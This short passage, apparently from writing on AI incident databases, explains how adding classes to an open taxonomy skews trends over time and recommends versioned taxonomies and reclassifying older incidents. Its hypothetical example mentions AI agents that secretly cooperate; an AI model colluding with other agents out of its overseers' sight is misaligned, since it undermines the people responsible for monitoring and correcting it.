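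An open taxonomy makes comparisons over time harder, because its classes change. If a database's maintainers added a class in 2027 for agents that secretly cooperate, and applied it only to new incidents, such cooperation would seem to have begun that year. To prevent this, they would need to keep the original descriptions, number each version of the taxonomy and reclassify older incidents whenever they added a class. Reclassifying incidents takes much less work with language models than it used to.
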